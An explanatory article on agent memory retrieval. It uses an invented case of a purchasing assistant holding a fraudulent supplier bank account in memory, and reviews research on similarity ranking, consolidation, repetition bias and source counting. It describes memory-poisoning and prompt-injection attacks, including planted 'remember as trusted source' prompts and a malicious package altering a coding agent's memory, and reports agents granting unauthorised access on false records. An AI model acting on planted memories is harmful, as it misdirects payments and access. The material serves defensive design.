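# Retrieval constraints for agent memory: source diversity, trust tiers, recency, policy precedence and conflicting evidence

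## How agents store and retrieve memories

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, such as reading email, querying a database, filling in a form or sending a payment. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions. It works from what it learned in training and from its context, which is the limited amount of text it receives at that moment. To use a supplier's message a month later, an agent therefore needs a store outside the model and a way to select the few stored items relevant to the task. Each item in the store is a memory record, which can be a statement, a summary, a preference, a rule or a note of something the agent did. According to Microsoft (2026), the store in commercial assistants typically holds a user's preferred style, details of past projects, key contacts and standing instructions such as "always respond formally".

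Most agents retrieve the records most similar to the task. This works well as long as the records are true, but similarity doesn't show whether they are.

### The life of a record

In an invented example, a company's purchasing assistant is sorting mail in June when it opens an email stating that Halden, a supplier, now uses a bank account ending in 9902. The assistant has no Halden invoice to pay that day, but the email is now in its context, and the assistant may save the information to memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways this happens. The email may explicitly tell the assistant to remember something. The assistant's standing instructions may tell it to save whatever looks relevant. The context may fill up, so that the system condenses the session into notes. Or the assistant may turn a finished task into a procedure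 for next time. The incoming text dictates the wording of the record only in the first case; in the others, the model judges what to keep.

In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, Du (2026) recommends several steps before storing records: filtering out noise, putting names and dates into one format, merging duplicates, and tagging each record with its time, source and a level of confidence. The tags matter later because a system can't rank records by source if it didn't save the source.

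The system may then consolidate its memories, using a language model to rewrite conversations or older records into shorter stored facts. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the store ends up with the single line "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". That line takes less space and is easier to use than three old conversations, but consolidation also discards information. Du notes that an instruction that came up only once, such as never to call the production database directly, may survive the first rewriting and vanish by the third. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that consolidation can also turn a hedged remark into a settled fact.

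The record then stays in the store until a new task arrives. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a test bed that takes agents through long series of tasks, describes what follows as a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Before each session, the memory system searches the store using the user's request as the query and adds the results to the context alongside the request. The model reads both and acts. After the session, the system writes a new record of what happened, including the agent's own actions. So after an agent has paid 9902 once, the store may contain the claim twice, in the original record and in the record of the payment.

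Researchers sort records into three kinds, using terms that *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces to the psychologist Endel Tulving's 1972 work. Episodic memory holds what happened on a particular occasion, such as the arrival of the email. Semantic memory holds what the agent takes to be true apart from any particular occasion, such as Halden's account number, and is usually condensed from episodes. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as the steps for paying an invoice. Errors in procedural memory can do the most direct damage. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which set out this scheme for agents, called writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to the other two.

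### Similarity and top-k retrieval

To make the store searchable, the system passes every record through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training arranges the arrows so that texts about similar things point in similar directions. The query gets an arrow too, and the system compares it with the arrow of each record by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

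sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The value is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system sorts the records by this value and gives the model the top k, where k is a small number the developer chooses. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes this method, top-k retrieval, as the standard form of memory search. It also notes that a record can be among the top k and still be one the agent should not use in that situation. Even when trust is not an issue, the most similar record may not be the most useful. In Du's example, a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

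Embeddings are also poor at representing numbers, which matters for account details. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on a thousand finance questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. One question asked who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers gave Alice either a 20% or a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they did no better than guessing on four-digit integers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that even recent large models often give closer embeddings to numbers that look alike than to numbers that are close in value. Neither study tested account numbers, where what matters is whether two numbers are the same, not which is larger. Still, similarity search shouldn't be expected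 to favor a correct account number, such as 4417, over a wrong one, such as 9902.

### The Generative Agents score

Many systems add other signals to similarity. The best-known recipe comes from Park and colleagues, whose *Generative Agents* (2023) described a simulated village of characters run by a language model. Each character kept a running list of observations, and the system scored every item on the list before deciding which to show the model:

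score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity just described. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record enters the list; "cleaning up the room" got a 2 and asking one's crush out on a date got an 8. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the system last retrieved the record. The system rescales each signal so that the lowest value in the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then takes a weighted sum. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

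The formula worked well for its original purpose, which was to create believable villagers, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use it. Yet none of its three terms measures whether a record is true. Each retrieval also resets the recency clock, so frequently retrieved records keep a high recency score and are more likely to be retrieved again. The formula therefore largely favours familiar claims, meaning those that come up easily because they were repeated, recently seen or often recalled. Repetition can also help a claim when memories are written, since, as Dash and colleagues note, a model that condenses a session tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance.

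### The Halden records

The invented case continues on 10 June, when someone asks the purchasing assistant which account to use for the Halden invoice. The store holds six relevant records.

| Record | Date | Where it came from | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | Finance administrator | A changed supplier account counts only after finance confirms it by phone |
| B | March | User | Halden's account ends in 4417 |
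| C | May | Supplier register | Halden's account ends in 4417 |
| D | June | Email | Halden's account ends in 9902 |
| E | June | Summary of the email in D | Halden's account ends in 9902 |
| F | June | Web page quoting the email in D | Halden's account ends in 9902 |

Ranking by similarity favours 9902 because an email about where to send payment for Halden's invoices uses nearly the same words as a question about where to pay one, and the email's summary and the web page repeat those words. Records B and C probably match less closely, since B is a passing remark and C is a line in a register. Record A mentions neither Halden nor an invoice, so it probably ranks last of the six, although it is the only one that has instructions for handling a change of account.

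Recency also favours 9902, since all three June records are newer than the other three. A simple count favours it too, by three records to two, with A supporting neither side. The count is misleading because D, E and F all trace back to a single email, but a program that only counts records cannot detect this.

Record A can still be left out when the signals are added together. Suppose the six records are the whole store, D is the most similar to the question, A is the least similar, and A has gone longest without being retrieved. After rescaling, A gets 0 for both relevance and recency, so its total cannot exceed 1, even if the model rated it the most important record. D gets 1 for relevance and more than 0 for recency, so it ranks above A whatever the importance ratings are. If k is 3, the model may well receive only D, E and F, which all agree, with no sign that anyone gave a different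 number.

Nothing in the table proves that 9902 is wrong, since suppliers do change banks. But the assistant would have arrived at 9902 the same way if the email were a fraud.

### Poisoning, honest error and age

If a fraudster did send the email, this is a case of memory poisoning: getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. Memory poisoning is related to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads during a task. The effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). With memory poisoning, the agent may retrieve a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. Dash and colleagues distinguish the two by effort, since injected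 text must be in the context every time, while poisoning needs only one successful write. An attacker can also use prompt injection to poison an agent's memory.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference memory makes with an email containing the false claim that a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the instruction as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable to attacks of this general kind, though to very different degrees.

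Outside the laboratory, Microsoft found 50 different prompts over 60 days that tried to plant lines such as "remember [Company] as a trusted source" in people's assistants, mostly through "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. They came from 31 companies, which were ordinary businesses seeking promotion. It is less clear how many of the attempts worked, since the effect varied between assistants and over time. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by the software-security organisation OWASP, describes a more serious case. Researchers at Cisco showed that installing a malicious package during routine programming work could alter the persistent memory of the coding agent Claude Code and so influence later sessions and other projects. Anthropic, its maker, then removed user memories from the system prompt, the block of instructions to which the model gives the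 most weight.

A memory can also go wrong without an attacker. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory and had the model repeatedly consolidate its experience of them. Its average success rate fell from 58.5% to 38.5% after ten rounds. Agents that could keep the raw episodes did better than agents that had to consolidate everything. Much of the damage from consolidation is omission. Even with the best method in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), about 8% of memory updates left out something they should have kept, while 0.14% corrupted a fact. In the Halden store, leaving out the words "only after finance confirms it by phone" would be enough to ruin record A.

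Records also go stale. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a note on which file defines a program's data loader. The note becomes wrong when someone reorganises the code, even though its text hasn't changed. If Halden did move banks in June, B and C are stale in this way, and the answer that protects against fraud is wrong.

A retrieval system may be able to identify where a record came from, how old it is, what it copies and which other records contradict it, but not the motive behind it. It has the same kinds of information to work with whether an error came from an attacker, a tired clerk or a careless summary. Rules against poisoning therefore also have to guard against honest mistakes and outdated records.

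### Retrieval constraints

A retrieval constraint is a rule, applied in addition to similarity to the query, that determines which records may reach the model, in what order, and with what labels. It can take five forms.

The bluntest rule excludes a record entirely. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, removes any record that the requesting agent lacks permission to read. It does this before ranking, so the record can't be retrieved however similar it is to the query. A milder rule caps the weight of one record or the combined weight of a group. For example, D, E and F together might count for no more than one record.

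Reordering keeps every record as a candidate but moves some up or down the ranking. MAP-Graph reorders the records that pass its permission check by scaling their scores by a measure of trust. Another system, described in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), adds a trust term to the similarity score in a weighted sum. The weights limit how large a difference in similarity trust can outweigh, so trust can never override similarity entirely. Reordering can also exclude records unintentionally. With k = 5, a record that drops from third place to seventh does not reach the model.

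Labelling adds a note that the model reads alongside the record, such as "from an email, sender not verified, June". It removes nothing from the store, but it leaves the model to determine how to use the record, so its effectiveness depends on how well the model uses the labels.

The last form requires a second check before the agent acts. *CoreSense* (2026), a design for robots, uses similarity only to find candidates. A separate gate then checks the evidence's source, age and scope and any conflicts in it, and returns one of four verdicts: proceed, observe again, abstain or escalate. For the Halden invoice, the second check would be a phone call to finance. Record A contains this requirement, but it has no effect if the search doesn't retrieve the record.

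## Why repeated and confident memories are believed

Retrieval determines which records reach the model, but a record can then influence the model for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. Four properties of a record are easy to confuse: familiarity, confidence of wording, credibility of source and corroboration.

In the Halden store, records D, E and F make the number 9902 familiar by repeating it. Confidence of wording is how firmly a record states its claim. "Halden's account ends in 9902" is firmer than "Halden has probably changed banks", though a language model could write either after reading the same email. Credibility is how reliable a source generally is on a subject, so a supplier register is more credible about bank accounts than an unverified email. Corroboration is support from a second origin that did not copy the first. Records D, E and F all go back to one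 email, so the 9902 claim has no corroboration. The 4417 claim has some if the user in record B and the register in record C did not get the number from the same place.

Credibility and corroboration help show whether a claim is true, while familiarity and firm wording are weak evidence at best. Anyone who can write to the memory store can make a claim both familiar and firmly worded by sending the same confident sentence twice.

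### The illusory truth effect in people

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. They had college students rate 60 statements over three sessions two weeks apart, with some statements repeated in later sessions and others appearing only once. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) reports that the students rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether the statements were true or false. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists later studies that found the effect after delays of minutes, weeks and months.

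Repetition has a modest effect on belief. An older meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, covering 51 studies published up to 2006, found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak or null results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

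The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. This habit can be sensible in everyday life. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) argues that people tend to choose reliable newspapers and trustworthy company, so a claim they have met before is somewhat more likely to be true than one they haven't. The habit fails when someone repeats a claim to exploit it, as advertisers do, and a memory store that accepts text from strangers can be exploited in the same way.

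Knowing that a source is unreliable only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 1992 paper by Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci as evidence that repetition can outweigh a source's credibility. Ye and colleagues note that labelling a source as unreliable may help only if people remember the label when they judge the statement. Labels on the claim itself have had mixed results. Marking false information as disputed by a fact-checker did little, while marking it plainly as false removed the effect. Unlike people, an agent's model doesn't have to remember where a claim came from, because the system can print the source beside the record at every retrieval, but the model still has to use that information.

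### Repetition effects in language models

During a task, repetition can affect a model only through the text in its context. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether it affects GPT-3, now a historical model. They gave the same task to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each participant rated 32 statements, for example on how interesting they were, and then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The second prompt to GPT-3 included its earlier ratings.

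For a statement in the middle of the six-point truth scale, earlier exposure raised the truth rating by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 points in GPT-3. It didn't raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance in either. The increase in truth ratings also disappeared in both people and GPT-3 when the first task had been to rate the statement's truth.

Newer models differ in how much repetition affects their truth ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues had four small models play a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. Each model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. Repetition raised truth ratings by about 1 point for Gemma-3-4b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by only 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's ratings.

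Qwen's ratings of importance rose even more than its ratings of truth. Psychologists call a general rise like this a mere exposure effect, to distinguish it from an effect on truth in particular. The distinction may matter little for agent memory, because a system that asks the model to rate the importance of each record, as the one in *Generative Agents* did, could favour repeated claims either way.

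It is hard to predict from these four models how a larger one would behave. Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together explained only 6.4% of the variation in ratings, while the surrounding posts explained about 25%, roughly as much as the statements themselves. The experiment also had no rival claim or named source, and the Halden case has both.

### Repetition against source credibility

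Schuster and colleagues included both. They tested 13 models with public weights, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Their questions were about 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. To create each of 7,440 conflicting pairs, the researchers changed one detail in an entity's description, such as a birth date or a headquarters. They showed the models the original and altered versions as two tables and asked a multiple-choice question about the detail, with one answer from each table. Because many models favour whichever table comes first or last, they asked every question with the tables in both orders.

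To isolate the influence of the source, they measured how the probability of an answer changed when they added source names:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

SP stands for source preference, and A is the answer in one of the two tables. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when A's table comes from a government agency and the other from a social media user, SP is 20 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the original 50% removes any preference the model already had for A.

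Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. The researchers had invented all the sources, with names such as @GrantedMortal7505, so the models were responding to the type of source and not to its track record. Asking a model which source was more credible did not reliably predict which one it would favour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one source as more credible but favoured the other when answering questions.

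The researchers then set social media users, the source the models favoured least, against a government agency. They added support to the social media side in three ways and measured how far each moved the models' preference from a baseline of one user against one agency.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.90 |
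| One table naming both users | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.04 |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when its table appeared twice, whether the tables came from two users or one. When a single table named both users, the models kept the government's answer. The two users' claim had more than five times the effect when it took up two tables instead of one, although the evidence was the same. Most of the effect came from the repeated text, since replacing the second user with a repeat of the first reduced the effect by only about 4 points.

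Research on eyewitness memory has found something similar in people. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility independently of repetition of misinformation* found that hearing false details from several sources misled people no more than hearing them repeatedly from one source.

In the Halden store, the 9902 claim would probably benefit in this way if the model received D, E and F as three separate items. Merging them into one entry that lists all three places might remove most of the advantage, but the system would first have to identify them as belonging together.

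Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to work out which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect of one user repeating a table more than the effect of two users each providing one, but in most cases it did not restore the models' original ranking of sources.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task, worked better. The researchers kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to give the answers the teacher gave without repetition, even when the student's own prompt contained a repeated table. The training minimised this quantity:

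L = 0.2 · KL(T(u) ‖ S(u)) + 0.8 · KL(T(u) ‖ S(r))

Here u is a prompt that shows each table once, and r is the same prompt with one table repeated. T and S are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The S(u) term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the S(r) term penalises any change that repetition causes.

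The student was trained on newspapers and private individuals, then tested on government agencies and social media users, which it had not seen in training. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 78.3% when government and social media sources conflicted. Between government and unnamed sources, it cut the effect by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, while the student kept 72.5% of the original preference for government. These results come from one small model. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would also have solved the problem in this simple setting. But in a real store, copies rarely match word for word, and matching records may have separate origins.

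The main experiments also forced the models to choose A or B without reasoning or looking for more evidence. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, and the ranking of sources held for 11 of the 13. All 13 are older than the models behind today's leading agents. A stronger model that reasons before answering may be less affected by repetition, but this would need to be tested.

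### Hedges, hearsay and confident wording

Alex Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* examines what happens to a claim's wording in storage and how that wording then affects an agent. The test case is an agent that controls access to resources and can grant, deny or escalate a request. Users have one of four clearance levels, which from lowest to highest are viewer, editor, admin and owner. A user named Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory lists her as an admin.

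Kwon first sent five versions of a message about Alice's supposed promotion to three memory stores. Two of them, mem0 and LangMem, are products that consolidate conversations into facts. The third, a control, kept each message verbatim. In one version, the sender complained about a broken coffee machine and mentioned in passing that Alice had "made admin last Friday", which mem0 stored as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". Both products turned all five versions into plain statements of fact that no longer mentioned who had made the claim.

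None of the five messages contained a word like "probably", although Kwon describes them as hedged. The products removed the speaker and the casual setting. A smaller test of Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a graph and tracks changes over time, gives better evidence about real hedges. Zep turned claims introduced by "rumor has it" into flat facts for 11 of 12 subjects, but did not do this for any of the 12 when the wording was "probably an admin".

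Keeping the original message protected only one of the five models Kwon tested as the access agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no unauthorised grants when it read the verbatim record. The other four granted access as often as they did with the consolidated version.

Kwon tested which part of the wording mattered by putting the false claim directly into the prompt in different forms and giving each model 72 access requests per form.

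| Form of the claim that Alice is an admin | Unauthorised grants, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 0.81 on all five |
| "A user states" | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| Forged "system of record" | 0.81 on all five |
| "Probably" | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| "A user thinks" | 0.00 on all five |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The 0.81 figure is a ceiling that depends on the mix of requests, because the models granted everything an admin could have and refused only what required an owner. Forged authority produced no more unauthorised grants than a bare assertion, while "probably" reduced them on every model. In a further test, "reportedly" had almost no effect, with four of the five models granting access as often as they did on the bare assertion. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 never discussed the word when explaining why they granted access. Sonnet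 noted that the evidence was weak in 18 of its 19 explanations for granting access.

To test whether the models were simply too willing to approve requests, Kwon made Alice a real admin whose memory record wrongly called her a viewer. All three models in this test refused her legitimate requests when the false record was confident.

Similarity search barely distinguishes hedged wording from confident wording. In the embedding model that Kwon used, "probably an admin" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the bare assertion, while a confident paraphrase had 0.90. A hedged record and a confident one would therefore probably rank about equally for the same query.

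When Kwon changed the consolidation instructions to make the extracting model keep any hedge or attribution, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 0.45 to 0.10. The agent still acted correctly on statements that had been confident from the start. This change protects against careless summaries, but an attacker can get around it by writing confidently.

Consolidation can also cause errors when everyone is honest. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone correctly mentions that Alice is an admin before the talk moves on. Alice later loses the role. When the correction came up in the same conversation, mem0 and LangMem both updated the record, and the agent made no unauthorised grants. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the old statement and did not mark it as out of date. The agent, running on Sonnet, then made unauthorised grants on 11 of 16 requests with mem0 (0.69) and 12 of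 16 with LangMem (0.75). Kwon constructed only four conversations, with four requests each, so the results can show how these errors arise but not how often they occur in practice.

### When source labels make a difference

Source names influenced every model that Schuster and colleagues tested but hardly any of Kwon's, and the set-ups probably explain much of the difference. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* had to choose between two equally plausible claims, so a source name could decide the choice. Kwon's models saw one claim with nothing against it, and the bare version already led them to grant everything an admin could have, so a more impressive source could not raise the rate further. A weaker source could have lowered it, but the words "a user states" did so substantially only on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rate fell to 0.47.

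The studies also measured different things. Schuster and colleagues recorded shifts in probability, which can reveal a small influence, while Kwon recorded final decisions, which change only when the influence is large enough. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies used different models and nobody ran both tests on the same ones. It fits another of Kwon's results, in which the agent also had a reliable directory that listed Alice as a viewer. The three models in that test followed the directory and made no wrong grants.

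For the Halden invoice, source labels would probably help most if the model received a record giving the account as 4417 alongside those giving 9902. If the search returns only D, E and F, there is no competing account number for the labels to support. Tentative wording in the record itself, such as "an email gives Halden's account as 9902, but nobody has confirmed this", may then help more than a source name.

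### The recall loop

Retrieval can also feed back into the ranking, since the *Generative Agents* formula resets a record's recency each time the system retrieves it.

Suppose a developer applies the formula's hourly decay of 0.995 to real hours, and the store holds one record for 4417 and one for 9902. Both are equally similar to the query and equally important, and the system last retrieved them 30 days ago, so each has a recency of 0.995^720, or about 0.03. The system then happens to retrieve the 9902 record, which resets its recency to 1. A day later, that record's recency is 0.995^24, or about 0.89, while the 4417 record's has fallen to about 0.02.

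If these are the highest and lowest values in the store, rescaling turns them into 1 and 0. The 9902 record now has an advantage as large as the whole difference between the most and least similar records. It will probably be retrieved in the next search too, which resets its recency again, although neither claim has gained any evidence. Measuring recency from the date a record was written would break this part of the loop, because retrieval would no longer affect the score.

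If the agent pays Halden at 9902, the payment record will also closely match the next question about Halden's account. Consolidation may later condense the email and the payment into "we pay Halden at 9902", with no mention of the email. When several of these records reach the model together, the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues measured could add to their existing ranking advantage.

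A direct test of the ranking loop would run the same tasks twice, once measuring each record's age from its last retrieval and once from the date it was written, and compare how often a false record was retrieved. Zhang and colleagues measured a related loop, in which a model keeps rewriting its memory from what it wrote before. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. When the model condensed all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. When it instead updated its memory after each puzzle, its success rate fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Ranking did not cause the decline, because the model had the whole memory in its context when it attempted the puzzles.

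The solutions were correct throughout, so the damage came from the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early summaries anchor later ones, so a small mistake can carry into the next rewrite and grow. They found that repetition in the input also did harm. After a stream of near-duplicate puzzles, the memory fitted those examples but generalised poorly to other puzzles of the same kind.

The problem also occurred in newer models that managed their own memories. A coding agent running on GPT-5.5 could revise or delete anything it had stored. It solved 78% of puzzles without memory and 80% at its peak with memory, but only 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, the same agent rose from 40% to 58% and then dropped to 48%.

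## Source diversity: counting independent origins

"Diverse evidence" in a rule can mean varied content, different named sources or independent origins. The three Halden records that give 9902 are worded differently and come from three named sources, but they all have the same origin.

Naming several sources can still persuade a model to accept a claim. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested language models on 80 false claims about invented people, each backed by three identical news reports. When the reports carried the names of three different outlets, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims and phi4 accepted 90%. When all three carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted 0% and phi4 accepted 62%. The text was the same in both cases, so the extra names added no evidence.

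### Maximal marginal relevance

The usual way to add variety to search results is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998. It picks records one at a time, and each time it takes the candidate d with the highest value of

λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

Here q is the query and s ranges over the records already picked. The first term raises a record's score for similarity to the query, and the second lowers it for similarity to the closest record already picked. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives more weight to variety. The fact-checking system in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) used a λ of 0.75 to choose 10 texts out of 40.

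Both terms measure text similarity, so MMR can diversify only content. Suppose it has already picked the supplier register (C) and the email (D) and has one place left. The user's remark (B) and the summary of the email (E) both have a similarity of 0.80 to the question. B is worded almost exactly like the register, with a similarity of 0.95, while E paraphrases the email more loosely, and its highest similarity to either selected record is 0.70. With λ at 0.75, B gets 0.75 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.36 and E gets 0.75 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.43. MMR therefore picks E, although it only restates the email, and drops B, a possible second independent source for 4417. A lower λ widens the gap. Since embeddings represent digits poorly, MMR might also treat a record that gives 4417 as a near-duplicate of one that gives 9902.

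Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, says such methods assume that similarity is a reasonable proxy for redundancy, which cannot be observed directly. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested how well similarity indicates common origin. A program grouped reports by text similarity and counted the groups. Changing how the reports were expressed moved the average count by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the number of true origins moved it by 0.040, which was indistinguishable from zero.

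MMR may still be worth using to save context space, though the evidence is mixed. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) notes that widely used frameworks include it as an option and that some pipelines that diversify their results gain several points on questions that need facts from multiple documents. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), MMR consistently worsened the ranking of results in single-subject collections.

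### The arithmetic of corroboration

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and every source is right 70% of the time. A source is then 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely to report an answer if that answer is right as if it is wrong. Each independent report of an answer therefore multiplies that answer's odds by 7/3, and each independent report of the other answer divides them by 7/3, so the final odds depend only on the difference between the two counts.

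| What the system counts | Support for 9902 | Support for 4417 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 3 | 2 | 7 to 3 for 9902 |
| Origins, if B and C are independent | 1 | 2 | 7 to 3 for 4417 |
| Origins, if B repeats C | 1 | 1 | Even |

Counting origins instead of records reverses the answer, but only if the user did not get the number from the register.

The wording of the records can't settle whether their sources are independent. Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right in every case. When two sources that are each right 70% of the time agree, their answer has a 70% chance of being right if one copied the other and about an 84.5% chance if they worked independently. The reports are identical in both cases, so any single estimate of that chance must be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

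An agent can still work with a probability of copying. Suppose the user is equally likely to have read the register or not. Given that C and D conflict, an independent user would match the register half the time, whereas a user who read it would always match it. The match therefore makes copying twice as likely as independence, so the chance that 4417 is right is about 57%, which is below the midpoint between 50% and 70%.

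Real account numbers have far more than two possible values, so two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong number, and a match between independent sources would be worth more than 7/3. But independence is hard to establish, even when neither record copied the other. The user and the register could both have taken 4417 from the same old invoice. Bara notes that a record of where claims came from can show that they are connected but cannot rule out every hidden common cause. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which may share a model family, a document collection or a tool and so make the same mistakes.

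### Partly dependent records

Counting every group of related records as one source can also discard evidence. If two clerks separately read an account number off the same blurry contract, their reports share any error in the contract, but comparing them may reveal a misreading. The two reports are therefore stronger evidence than one report, but weaker than two reports from independent sources.

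For numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, Bara gives the number of independent reports that m related ones are worth:

m_eff = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The correlation ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from their common source. At ρ = 1, the reports are copies and together count as one. At ρ = 0.5, three reports count as 1.5 independent reports, and any number of reports counts as at most 2.

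Bara tested the consequences by having a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. Two methods then combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the method that treated them as independent produced ranges that were far too narrow and contained the true figure only 26.3% of the time. The method that allowed for the shared memo stayed between 85% and 94%. When 16 estimates each came from a separate memo, both methods' ranges contained the true figure 92.7% of the time.

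Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much is lost by counting each source once. In their simulated cases, a single report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and 1 if they always err together.

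They then told language models to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly in all 744 cases where the reports erred independently, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities as a result. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of those cases, yet its answers improved. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made its answers worse when the reports erred independently and improved them when the reports were fully dependent. Developers therefore can't judge such an instruction by how well a model follows it.

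Counting the Halden email once is right, because the summary and the web page add nothing about which account is correct. When people or agents have separately examined the same document, a somewhat higher limit would waste less.

### Grouping, caps and quotas

To group records by origin, a system has to store an origin identifier with each record and keep it whenever it condenses or copies that record. The summary (E) would then have the same identifier as the email (D). The web page (F) is harder to group because it arrived separately and may not cite the email it quotes.

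Once records are grouped by origin, the system can cap how many places each origin gets. With k = 3 and a cap of one, D, E and F share one place, and the other two probably go to B and C. A looser cap might allow two places but limit the group's combined weight. The finance administrator's rule about changed accounts (A) could still be left out, because the cap doesn't raise its low similarity score.

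A quota instead reserves at least one place for a record from another origin. If similarity alone would return D, E and F, the quota replaces one of them with B or C. This keeps more detail from the email, but the model still receives 9902 twice and 4417 once, and repetition alone can sway it. The record in the reserved place should also meet a minimum relevance threshold, or an unrelated record may fill it. If no second origin exists, the system can tell the model that everything it retrieved goes back to one email.

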